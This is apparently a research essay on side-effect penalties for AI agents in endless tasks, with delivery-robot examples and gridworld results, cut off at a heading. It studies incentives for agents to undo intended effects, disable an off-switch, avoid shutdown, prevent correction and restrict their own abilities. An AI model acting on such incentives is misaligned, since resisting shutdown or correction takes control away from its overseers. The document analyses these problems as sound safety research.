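One possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The penalty then covers everything that is still different because of the agent, including changes its designer wanted, and the agent can avoid further penalties by undoing those changes. This is called offsetting. In the usual example, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt, then puts it back on because the vase would have broken without the agent.

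The agent is rewarded once but penalized at every step, so its incentive to undo an effect grows with the length of the task. If a rescued vase counts as a distance of d from the baseline, leaving it safe incurs a total discounted penalty of λd/(1 − γ) in an endless task, while putting it back may incur almost none. A robot that has worked for years has accumulated thousands of such effects. It reduces its penalty most by undoing those that are easy to undo, which need not be the harmful ones. If it delivered a medicine that saved someone's life, the patient's survival counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as they live.

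### One charge for each change

With a stepwise inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. The owner's decision to give the vase away becomes part of the baseline, so the robot has no reason to block the door.

The drawback is that a single penalty has to outweigh everything the robot gains afterwards. Under relative reachability, the robot receives a penalty of 0.5λ once for breaking the vase, so the vase survives only if λ is above 0.4/(1 − γ). With inaction since the start as the baseline and the same deviation measure, the robot receives that penalty at every step, so λ only has to be above 0.4.

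| Discount factor γ | Smallest λ that saves the vase, inaction since the start | Smallest λ that saves the vase, stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 400 |

Using the larger weight would also scale up every other penalty. If the reachability discount γᵣ is 0.9, a muddy floor that the robot could mop in one step scores 0.05. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 40, the robot gets a penalty of 2 for making this mess, so it would turn down a delivery with a reward of 1 that left a few footprints. With the other baseline and λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.02 for each step the footprints stay on the floor.

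### Simulating two futures of doing nothing

In its simplest form, stepwise inaction also misses delayed damage. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent takes only no-ops from some point on. The agent runs one rollout from the state after its action and another from the state after a no-op, and the penalty measures the difference between them. If the action knocks a vase off a windowsill, the vase hits the ground in the first rollout but stays on the windowsill in the second.

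Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step. If V₀ is the value of a state (how reachable some target is from there, for example) and V₁, V₂ and so on are the values after one, two or more no-ops, they use the weighted sum

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

The weights add up to 1, so breaking the vase at once still incurs a penalty of 0.5λ. If the robot instead clears its short route by moving the vase onto a slow conveyor belt that drops it after n no-ops, the two futures differ only from step n onwards, and the penalty is 0.5λγⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the smallest λ that protects the vase rises from 4 to about 11.5 for a ten-step belt and about 776 for a fifty-step belt.

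Without the rollout, reachability would miss this damage until the robot could no longer prevent it. Reachability depends only on what the robot could do, so a whole vase remains reachable as long as the robot could still take it off the belt. The rollout reveals the damage earlier because it simulates what happens if the robot does nothing.

The planning agents of Turner and colleagues compared the two futures only at step 9. In those short episodes, the length of the rollout did not affect the results once it was long enough to include the relevant events. In an endless task, no rollout is long enough to guarantee this. A comparison after nine steps misses the effect of a belt that takes ten, and an agent that looks for the lowest-penalty way to clear its route will find the slower belt.

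The weighted sum has no cut-off, but a computer has to stop the simulation somewhere. To cover 99% of the weight, a rollout needs 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999, and the agent needs a separate rollout for each action it considers. In a deterministic environment, it can save computation by storing the sum for each state and updating it from the stored sum for the state that a no-op leads to.

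Rollouts can also penalize an agent for damage that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent in the middle of a jump can't plan its landing in the simulation, because it has to do nothing after the first action. Similarly, a robot that lifts the vase to dust under it would receive a penalty as if it were about to drop the vase. They would rather simulate a different policy after the first action, such as the agent's current one. But then the penalty depends on the policy it is meant to shape, and it changes whenever the agent learns.

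### When doing nothing is the harmful choice

All of this assumes that a no-op is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Rollouts help only a little. Suppose the next bend is always n steps ahead. The future with spilled coffee and the future without it differ until the car leaves the road and are much the same afterwards, so the penalty for the spill is only a fraction 1 − γⁿ of its normal size. This fraction is smaller for more patient agents. With γ = 0.9, it is 41% for a bend five steps away and 10% for a bend one step away. With γ = 0.99, it is about 5% and 1%.

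Penalizing gains as well as losses adds a worse problem. Suppose attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the car intact. With γ = 0.9, a no-op at the edge of a bend has a value of 1 because the car crashes, while steering has a value of 10. AUP therefore penalizes the agent by 9λ for staying on the road, and does so again at the next bend.

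A baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem. Lindner and colleagues mention an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI had never acted, the car would have crashed at the first bend, so for the rest of the journey the agent compares its situation with one in which the car has already crashed.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default for the car, but say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem open for any task that needs continuous control. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues offers a partial defence, arguing that the baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default, which may well be bad but which the agent did not cause.

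That seems right for an agent that has just arrived, but less convincing for one that has been driving for an hour, since the car is moving because of the agent's own earlier actions. Similarly, the delivery robot's customers may have given up their other suppliers after a few years. A single missed parcel still does little harm, but a long inaction rollout now simulates a town that has run out of supplies. A good deal of damage would look small compared with that outcome.

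### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds built to provoke each kind of bad behavior. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal elsewhere. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt. The vase world uses the conveyor belt described above, with 50 points for rescuing the vase and 20 steps per episode.

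The agents learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 1 was the desired behavior and 0 the bad one. Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so adding a penalty could raise these scores only a little but could lower them a lot.

| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
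|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | fine | fine | fine |
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility | takes the sushi away | fine | fine |
| Vase | Unreachability, γᵣ = 0.99 | fine | puts the vase back | fine |
| Vase | Unreachability, γᵣ = 1 | fine | fine | fine |
| Vase | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 0.99 | fine | puts the vase back | fine |
| Vase | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 1, losses only | fine | fine | fine |
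| Vase | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 1, gains and losses | fine | puts the vase back | fine |
| Vase | Attainable utility, losses only | fine | mixed | fine |
| Vase | Attainable utility, gains and losses | fine | puts the vase back | fine |

Some of the good results are accidental. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state as its baseline because the agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was always 1 and had no effect on its behavior. Krakovna later called this an artifact of the gridworld. The mixed result for attainable utility probably occurred because learning had not converged.

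The undiscounted measures that count only losses pass the vase test for a better reason. They don't penalize taking the vase off the belt, because that is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with AUP. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. With inaction since the start as the baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, it did neither.

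Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off-switch alone under every penalty they tried with the starting state as its baseline, but in tests by Turner and colleagues, an agent with the corresponding version of AUP disabled it. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 and report that this agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each test.

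The experiments clearly favor stepwise inaction, but they are weak evidence about long runs. The agents had a perfect model of what a no-op does, nobody in the gridworlds adapted to them, and 20 steps were too few for the world without the agent to diverge from the actual one. The tests also treat all offsetting as bad, a view Krakovna no longer holds.

### Effects the agent ought to undo

The 2020 paper makes its case with the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

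Suppose the delivery robot needs one step to close the door and misses a delivery worth 1 during that step. If it leaves the door open, the wind breaks the vase during the same step. At γ = 0.9, the stepwise penalty for opening the door is 0.45λ. Once the door is open, closing it only makes the robot miss a delivery, so no λ will make the robot close it. (On AXRP, Krakovna added that the robot may even be penalized for closing the door, since this departs from the new default.) A large λ can still protect the vase, but only by keeping the robot indoors, even though it could open the door and close it again without harming anything.

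If the baseline is inaction since the start, the robot is penalized 0.5λ at every later step for leaving the door open. It closes the door if λ is above 2(1 − γ), which is 0.2 at γ = 0.9.

The paper concludes that whether an agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's goal. The agent should close the door, since opening it was only a means of getting to the shop, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, since rescuing the vase was the task. The stepwise inaction baseline discourages offsetting in both cases, so the paper recommends comparing against inaction since the start and using the task reward to protect what the task achieved. In the conveyor belt world, the designer would give a reward for every step in which the vase is off the belt, rather than a single reward for the rescue. If the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step, the agent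 would lose more by putting the vase back than it would save.

Another fault of a one-off reward is that the agent may be able to collect it repeatedly, and in an endless task it would have no reason to stop. Krakovna said that in the first version of the vase world, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time. The designers then changed the world so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

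Many tasks never reach a finished state, and Lindner and colleagues see two more problems with rewarding such states. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The delivery robot's incentive to avoid being switched off would keep growing. Suppose it earns 0.01 per step for every parcel that has stayed delivered. After 1,000 parcels, it earns 10 per step for work it has already done, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.9. All its future deliveries by the short route are worth about 10. If switched off, it would lose around eleven times as much as it would have under the old reward, and the loss grows with every parcel.

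When Daniel Filan interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, he doubted that a designer could list in the reward all the effects people want from an agent's cancer cure, such as longer lives. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult.

Another option is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent completes a subtask, though Krakovna thought this a bit ad hoc. It also does little for a robot that delivers a parcel at every step, because the baseline would restart at every step and so be the same as stepwise inaction. For a robot with one large job a month, the baseline would fall between stepwise inaction and an inaction baseline that never restarts.

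Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may undo. It could undo anything except what follows from reaching the goal. This requires a goal state, and they leave tasks with a steady stream of rewards as an open question.

### Agents that restrict themselves

Whichever of these baselines is used, penalties on lost or gained abilities can make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would give up reward now to take choices away from its later self. Armstrong showed this for AUP with the example of a robot that gives up the ability to move south for a few steps.

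In an endless variant of the delivery robot example, the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time the robot presses a red button. The robot forever repeats a round that takes it from ten steps away from the button to one step away and back. Its task never requires pressing the button. But each step towards the button makes the auxiliary goal easier to achieve and each step away makes it harder, and AUP penalizes both changes. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties over all future rounds total about 0.53λ.

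Now suppose the robot can lock its arm, which it doesn't need for deliveries, without losing any time. With its arm locked, it can't press buttons, so it incurs a penalty of about 0.31λ for the lost ability as it sets off. It incurs no penalty afterwards, because the value of the auxiliary goal is then zero wherever it goes. The robot therefore locks its arm, which only prevents it from pressing buttons it was never going to press.

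*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that the inconsistency comes from how the penalty measures the agent's abilities, not from the stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every step. Calculating an ability requires finding the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can change the penalty by changing which actions are available.

If the calculation of a penalty doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the penalty is an ordinary reward function. It depends only on the current state when the baseline is the starting state or inaction since the start, and on the previous and current states when the baseline is stepwise inaction. An agent that maximizes an ordinary reward has no incentive to restrict its own future actions, so a distance computed from features, such as whether the vase is whole, avoids the problem with any of these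 baselines.

Armstrong adds the caveat that a designer can describe the locked arm as part of the state of the world, so that pressing a button in that state has the same effect as a no-op. The agent then formally has a fixed set of actions and an ordinary reward, and counts as consistent, but it still locks its arm.

The designer could instead calculate the auxiliary values as if the arm always worked. The robot would then gain nothing by locking the arm, but the penalty would no longer reflect any real loss of the robot's abilities, and AUP protects the vase by penalizing such losses.

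## Replacing the final state with a random end or a later task

A designer can give an endless run a last state by supposing that it stops at a random moment. Say the run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues. It then ends right after the first step with probability 1 − γ, right after the second with probability γ(1 − γ), and right after the third with probability γ²(1 − γ). If the distances from the baseline after these steps are d₁, d₂ and d₃, the expected distance at the end of the run is

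(1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

If a run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, the expected penalty at its final state is the accumulated discounted penalty multiplied by 1 − γ. Final impact can therefore be measured without fixing a final state in advance. The robot collects its second reward with probability γ, its third with probability γ², and so on, so its expected undiscounted total is the ordinary discounted return. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace this identity back to Derman in 1970. They point out that it turns an endless discounted problem into one whose runs have no maximum length but end with probability 1.

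### A run that may end at any step

Suppose the designer applies a penalty of λ times the distance at the random end, without discounting. In the vase example with γ = 0.9, the short route earns an expected 10 and leaves the vase broken whenever the run stops, so it returns 10 − λ. The long route returns 8, so the agent leaves the vase intact if λ is above 2. The threshold is the same for a job of ten undiscounted deliveries, because a run with a 10% chance of ending after each step lasts ten steps on average.

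With a fixed inspection date, the robot can break the vase the day after. A random end leaves no such safe time, because however long the robot has been running, the run is as likely to end at the next step as it was at the start. The robot also mops at once if λ is above 1, since each step of delay adds a 10% chance that the run ends with mud on the floor.

The identity also explains why the distance-impact penalty starts to work when we drop γ from its formula. Its total is then λ times the expected distance at the random end, plus a constant.

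Even with γ left in, the distance-impact penalty can have some effect if the run can actually end. Suppose the robot discounts by 0.9 and has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. Breaking the vase brings a penalty of 0.9λ, followed by offsetting rewards that stop if the robot breaks down and total about 0.82λ on average. The net penalty is about 0.08λ, so a λ above about 22 protects the vase, whereas no λ would if the robot could never break down.

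The identity holds only on average. At γ = 0.9, about half of all runs end within seven steps, and about one in 200 lasts longer than fifty. Ribera Borrell and colleagues caution that the two versions may behave differently in numerical work.

The end must also be independent of what the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher give an engine failure and somebody shutting down a robot as examples of random ends, and note that a constant γ may describe them badly if they depend on states or actions. Shutting down a robot usually does depend on them, since an owner who hears glass break is more likely to switch the robot off. When the agent can influence the end, Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that its expected return is the expected number of steps times the average reward per step. The agent then gains by prolonging the run if the average is positive and by ending it if the average is negative.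 If the vase is already broken and the accumulated penalty is 1.2 per step, the delivery robot loses at least 0.2 at every step, so it could get a higher return by driving off a loading dock to end the run.

### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

With a random end, the designer still has to choose a deviation measure. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive one from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Nobody resets the room between the two tasks, so a robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it.

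At each step, the agent receives its task reward plus

β · D(s) · (average of Vᵢ(s) over all later tasks i)

Here Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do task i starting from state s, and β sets how much later tasks count. Each state is the goal of one possible task, and all tasks are equally likely. Reaching the goal earns 1, discounted for the steps it takes. The factor D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ if it doesn't.

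The factor 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the current task ends and the later task begins, because Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues. An agent that stays in one state forever collects (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 times the value of that state, the same as if the task ended there. It therefore has no reason to prolong a task to avoid a bad final reward, unlike the agents in the kitchen experiments, whose extra reward arrives only at the end.

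The vase example has two states, so there are two possible later tasks. With a whole vase, the robot is at one goal and one step from the other, for an average value of 0.95. With a broken vase, the average is 0.5. Over an endless run, the extra reward totals 0.95β if the robot never breaks the vase and about 0.55β if it takes the short route from the start. The short route earns 2 more in delivery reward, so β must exceed about 4.9 to keep the robot from breaking the vase. At γ = 0.99, β must exceed about 41, because the gain from the short route grows with γ while the extra reward cannot total more than β.

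An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state, which amounts to having a single later task. It shares the flaw of the unreachability penalty, since after one irreversible act the agent has no incentive to avoid further damage.

### Filtering out tasks that were going to fail anyway

Rewarding later tasks gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Suppose the owner will take the vase away unless the robot blocks the door, and the robot could always throw the vase out itself. If the robot blocks the door, it can still do both tasks that need the vase and tasks that need it gone. In a two-state example in the paper with the same structure, the robot interferes unless tasks that need the vase gone are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need it present, which is ten times at γ = 0.9 and a hundred times at γ = 0.99.

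Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. They imagine a reference agent that has followed this policy from the start for as many steps as the real agent has acted. They then draw a later task, which both agents pursue from the states they have reached, and give the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent N′, the value of the task is γ^max(N, N′). In a deterministic environment, this is the smaller of the two agents' separate values. If the vase would have left the house anyway, the reference agent can never finish a task that needs it, so the real agent earns nothing for that task whether or not it blocked the door.

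When the task reward is removed and only the extra reward remains, no policy does better than the baseline policy. For any later task, max(N, N′) is at least N′, so the agent's value can't exceed what the reference agent would get alone. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so N = N′ and it reaches this upper limit. Summing over tasks and steps gives the result. In deterministic environments, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with inaction since the start as the baseline.

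The proof needs a deterministic environment because otherwise two agents that both do nothing can end up in different states. For example, the visitor might have a 10% chance of knocking over the vase, drawn independently for the robot and the reference agent. If the robot does nothing, both vases survive 81% of the time. If it keeps the visitor out, its own vase always survives and the reference agent's survives 90% of the time, so the value of a task that needs a whole vase rises from 0.81 to 0.9. The value of the task of reaching a broken vase barely changes, from 0.901 to 0.9. The robot therefore gains by keeping the visitor out. Using the same random seed for both agents would solve this, but that is only possible in a simulation.

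Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. Three were the sushi world, the room with the box, and a room where the shortest path to the goal breaks a vase. In the other two, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so the task itself is irreversible. For each agent, the researchers used the largest β that still let it do its task fully, or at least 90% as well for the neural-network agents. The table gives the average number of bad actions per episode.

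| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Later tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Later tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Later tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

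The exact version with a baseline made no mistakes, though it estimated the extra reward from only ten sampled tasks. The neural network, which estimates the value of reaching any goal from any state, did worse as the worlds grew, avoiding about three quarters of the side effects with two coins and about two thirds with three. The baseline made a difference only in the sushi world, the only one where something moves by itself, so the evidence for the filter comes from one environment. All the agents learned in episodes, so the experiments don't show how the method performs in one unbroken run.

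The later tasks are also simple, since each only requires the agent to reach a state once. Krakovna and colleagues expect that more complicated tasks will mostly decompose into such steps. That seems right for putting flowers in a vase, but less so for a job that never ends, such as keeping the vase whole for an owner who likes to look at it.

### Learning the true goal after a delay

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, allow any reward that depends on the state. They also start from AUP's original motive, that the designer may have got the reward wrong. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) described reward design as a game in rounds, in which the designer writes a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designer corrects it. The 2022 paper formalizes one such correction as a delayed specification game.

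The players are a human and an assistant. Both see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function R. The assistant knows a probability distribution over what R might be. At a random step, called the correction time, the human announces R in full. The assistant can't influence when this happens. Until then, the human does nothing and the assistant can't learn anything about R. Once the assistant knows R, it should act optimally for R, so the only open question is how it should act before the correction.

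Many jobs have this form. An Uber driver without a passenger or a delivery robot between jobs can wait where the next request is likely to be easy to reach, and an empty restaurant prepares for a range of orders.

To state the solution, Turner and colleagues use a measure they call POWER. For a state s it is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

where V_R(s) is the best return the agent could get from s if the true reward were R, and E averages over the possible reward functions. In words, POWER is the average reward per step that the agent could expect from the next step on, if somebody told it the goal now and it then did as well as possible. It leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

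Their main theorem splits the assistant's expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, into two parts. With t as the correction time, it equals

(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

where R̄ is the average of all the possible reward functions. Before the correction, the assistant's actions can't depend on the true goal, so on average it earns R̄. Afterwards it earns the best possible return from wherever it happens to be. The assistant therefore has to balance doing well on the average goal against being in a good position when the news arrives.

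The best policy could in general depend on how long the assistant has already waited. A designer who knows only the average wait can avoid this by supposing that the correction comes with the same probability p at every step, where 1/p is the average wait. Among all distributions with that average, this one assumes the least. It also has no memory, so a long wait tells the assistant nothing about how much longer it will last. Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy then depends only on the current state, and that an agent can find it by maximizing an ordinary reward

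R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V_R(s)]

with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. At each step the correction comes with probability p and brings the whole future value V_R. Otherwise the agent gets the average reward for one step and carries on. The discount factor is smaller than γ because the next uncorrected step may never come. This turns a problem with hidden information, which is very hard to solve in general, into an ordinary Markov decision process, for which efficient methods exist. Turner and colleagues regard the future-task approach as roughly the special case in which each possible goal rewards a single state.

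### The vase and the delayed goal

Suppose the delivery reward counts until the correction, and the robot then pursues a new goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step. The same derivation gives R′, with the delivery reward in place of the average R̄. The short route earns 0.2 more per step, which R′ multiplies by 1 − p. Let Δ be the amount by which breaking the vase lowers the expected value of the new goal. R′ multiplies it by p, so the robot spares the vase if

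Δ > 0.2(1 − p)/p

The last column of the table assumes that the new goal either gives a reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact, for a total discounted reward of 10 at γ = 0.9, or does not depend on the vase.

| Chance of correction per step | Average wait | Smallest loss of future value that saves the vase | Chance needed that the new goal is about the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.2 | 2% |
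| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1.8 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 3.8 | 38% |
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 9.8 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 19.8 | impossible |

At γ = 0.9, a goal with a reward of at most 1 per step is worth at most 10. At p = 0.01, the robot would break the vase even if it knew that its next task was to look after the vase. The same happens whenever the average wait for the next task is more than 51 steps, or 501 steps at γ = 0.99.

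In the game itself, the reward before the correction and the goals after it come from the same distribution. If the designer thinks the vase might matter, R̄ is therefore already lower for states in which it is broken, so the robot has a reason to spare it even without thinking ahead. When that reason is absent, the robot can still have a reason to spare the vase because of later goals. Suppose half the possible goals add 1 per step to the delivery reward while the vase is whole, and the other half subtract 1 because the owner wants the shelf cleared. The vase is worth nothing on average, but a robot that leaves it whole can serve either goal, since it can always break the vase later. Breaking it now lowers the expected value by 3.4, which is enough to make the robot spare the vase at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.05.

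### How the game resembles an impact penalty

With a constant chance of correction, Turner and colleagues also show that a policy solves the game if it is optimal, again with the discount factor (1 − p)γ, for the reward

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p)) · E[V_R(s′) − V_R(s)]

where s′ is the state that some baseline policy would have reached by now. (If the baseline policy involves chance, the formula averages over s′.) This looks like an impact penalty with weight p/(1 − p), in which the deviation measure is the loss of attainable value.

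The resemblance is partly superficial. In the delayed specification game, the agent can't influence s′, so the baseline only adds a constant at each step and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The result therefore holds for any baseline policy. A robot that expects its next goal to involve the vase will keep the owner from giving the vase away if it loses little enough reward by doing so. In the future-task approach, the baseline limits the reward the agent can get for each task, which removes the incentive to block the door.

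The game also rewards gains in attainable value, whereas AUP penalizes changes in either direction. A gain for one goal can therefore make up for a loss for another, so a robot that broke the vase but acquired the keys to the storeroom might still gain reward overall. Krakovna and colleagues make a related objection to empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. An agent that replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which then fell off and broke, might have as much empowerment as before.

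Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count gains are still "more of an art than a science".

### A correction that never comes, and a very patient agent

As the expected correction time grows, the second part of the theorem shrinks toward zero and the agent can do no better than maximize R̄. Concern for impact vanishes, as it does with a distant final state, because discounting shrinks the value of everything after the correction. If the correction comes at a known step T, that value is multiplied by γ^T. If it comes at random and γ = 0.9, the average factor is 0.47 at p = 0.1, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.009 at p = 0.001. An agent that nobody will ever correct has no reason in this framework to keep its options open.

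In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws the opposite conclusion. He interprets the weight λ in AUP as the odds of correction, p/(1 − p), and infers that AUP becomes more conservative as the expected correction moves further away. But these odds go to zero as p does, so the penalty gets weaker. Turner's paper with Saxena and Tadepalli omits this remark.

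At the other limit, γ = 1, only future ability counts. The wait before the correction is finite, so reward earned during it contributes nothing to a long-run average, and the agent should maximize POWER at the moment of correction. The delivery robot would avoid breaking the vase if there were any chance that a later goal would require it. It would also stop delivering parcels if charging its battery instead made it slightly more capable.

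If the agent can also reach any state from any other, POWER at γ = 1 is the same in every state, just as AUP's normalized values were, so every way of behaving before the correction is equally good.

The two limits conflict, so what matters is which one the agent is closer to. If the new goal is about the vase with probability q, the loss Δ is q/(1 − γ), and the robot spares the vase when

pq > 0.2(1 − γ)(1 − p)

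If p equals 1 − γ, q has to be just under 0.2 for a patient agent, whatever the exact γ. If the correction is a tenth as likely, no q is enough. For an agent with a very long run ahead, the average wait for a correction therefore has to be short compared with 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps over which the agent looks ahead. The agent becomes more careful if γ rises while the designers check in as often as before, and less careful if the checks lapse.

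### Scores in two gridworlds

Turner and colleagues used the game to evaluate AUP in two of the earlier gridworlds, the one with the crate and the one with the pacing human. They compared an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.01 to an agent that simply maximized the task reward. Each agent acted for ten steps on its original reward and then received a new goal that neither had seen. Its score was the return under the new goal, counting both the first ten steps and the best possible return from the state it had reached.

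The experiment used three kinds of new goal: a set of 1,000 random reward functions, the intended goal, and the intended goal with its signs reversed. The intended goal gives 1 for being at the target and −2 for having caused the side effect. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

| New goal | Crate world | Human world |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
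| Random goals, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Intended goal | 472 | 495 |
| Intended goal reversed | −2 | −20 |

The discount factor was 0.996, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 250, and a penalty of 2 at every step subtracts 500. AUP's advantage on the intended goal therefore comes almost entirely from avoiding the side effect, which is what it was built to do. The reversed goal rewards the side effect, and the AUP agent lost little on it because it could still cause the damage when given that goal, whereas an agent that has already pushed a crate into a corner can't bring it back out.

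On random goals, AUP did clearly better than the ordinary agent in the crate world but about the same in the world with the human. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. One guess is that bumping into somebody matters a great deal to people but changes little about which states an agent can reach later, so it hardly affects the agent's ability to achieve random goals.

These scores provide little evidence about the trade-off in the theorem. With γ = 0.996 and a correction after ten steps, the steps before the correction carry about 4% of the total weight, so the test is close to the limit where only future ability counts. The researchers also tried a version of AUP without the absolute value. As printed, its formula penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses, yet it led to the same behavior before the correction and the same scores as AUP. Since the test gave the same results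 for two penalties that treat losses in opposite ways, it can't show which is closer to solving the game.

### An agent that guards its own abilities

Turner and colleagues warn that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximize its own POWER in a world it shares with people. The agent may prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. It may also wander so far away that they can no longer easily reach it.

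Neither can happen inside the game, because the correction time is independent of what the assistant does. The assistant would not want to avoid the correction anyway, because once it knows the goal, it can do what is best for that goal. On average, this is at least as good as the best single compromise between the possible goals. The argument assumes that the assistant values whatever goal the human announces, and that the distribution over goals includes the human's actual goal.

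A deployed agent may meet neither condition. The theorem converts the game into the fixed reward R′, in which the correction appears only as the number p. An agent that maximizes R′ has reason to keep its ability to pursue many goals, which a real correction may take away. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 per step, p is 0.1, and any later goal would pay 1 per step for as long as the robot is on. At each step while it is on, R′ gives it 0.9 for deliveries and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for its ability to pursue later goals. When it is off, it gets nothing. The term meant to protect the vase therefore raises what the robot loses by being switched off from 0.9 to 1.9 per step. AUP would at least penalize the robot for disabling the switch.

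Turner proves more generally in the thesis that, in a wide range of environments where somebody can shut the agent down, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown. POWER averages over many reward functions, so it will tend to favor staying on. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out that the objection to AUP, that it protects the agent's own options, also applies to the future-task approach.

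One response is to handle correction separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent shuts down when somebody presses a button and neither prevents nor causes the press. It starts from a limitation of earlier work on the off-switch game, in which an AI accepts shutdown because it is unsure what the human wants. That result assumes the AI is already trying to serve the human's goals, much as the delayed specification game does. The off-switch goal in Nayebi's five-goal design uses a direct test of whether the switch works in a given state: if the agent waits for the human and then receives the command to switch off, it must enter one of its "off" states. A robot out of radio range fails this test even if it has kept many options open.

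Another response is to measure other people's abilities instead of the agent's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that increases people's power to pursue many possible goals, with extra weight on those who have little. In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the robot models how people would act under each possible goal, without forming beliefs about what they actually want. It calculates how well they could achieve each goal, then combines the results over goals, over people and finally over all future times. This objective needs no final state or correction time, so it suits an agent that runs forever, but it requires a good model of human behavior. The robot might also stop an owner from throwing out an old vase, because the owner would have slightly fewer options afterwards.

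## Setting the penalty's weight, and using constraints instead

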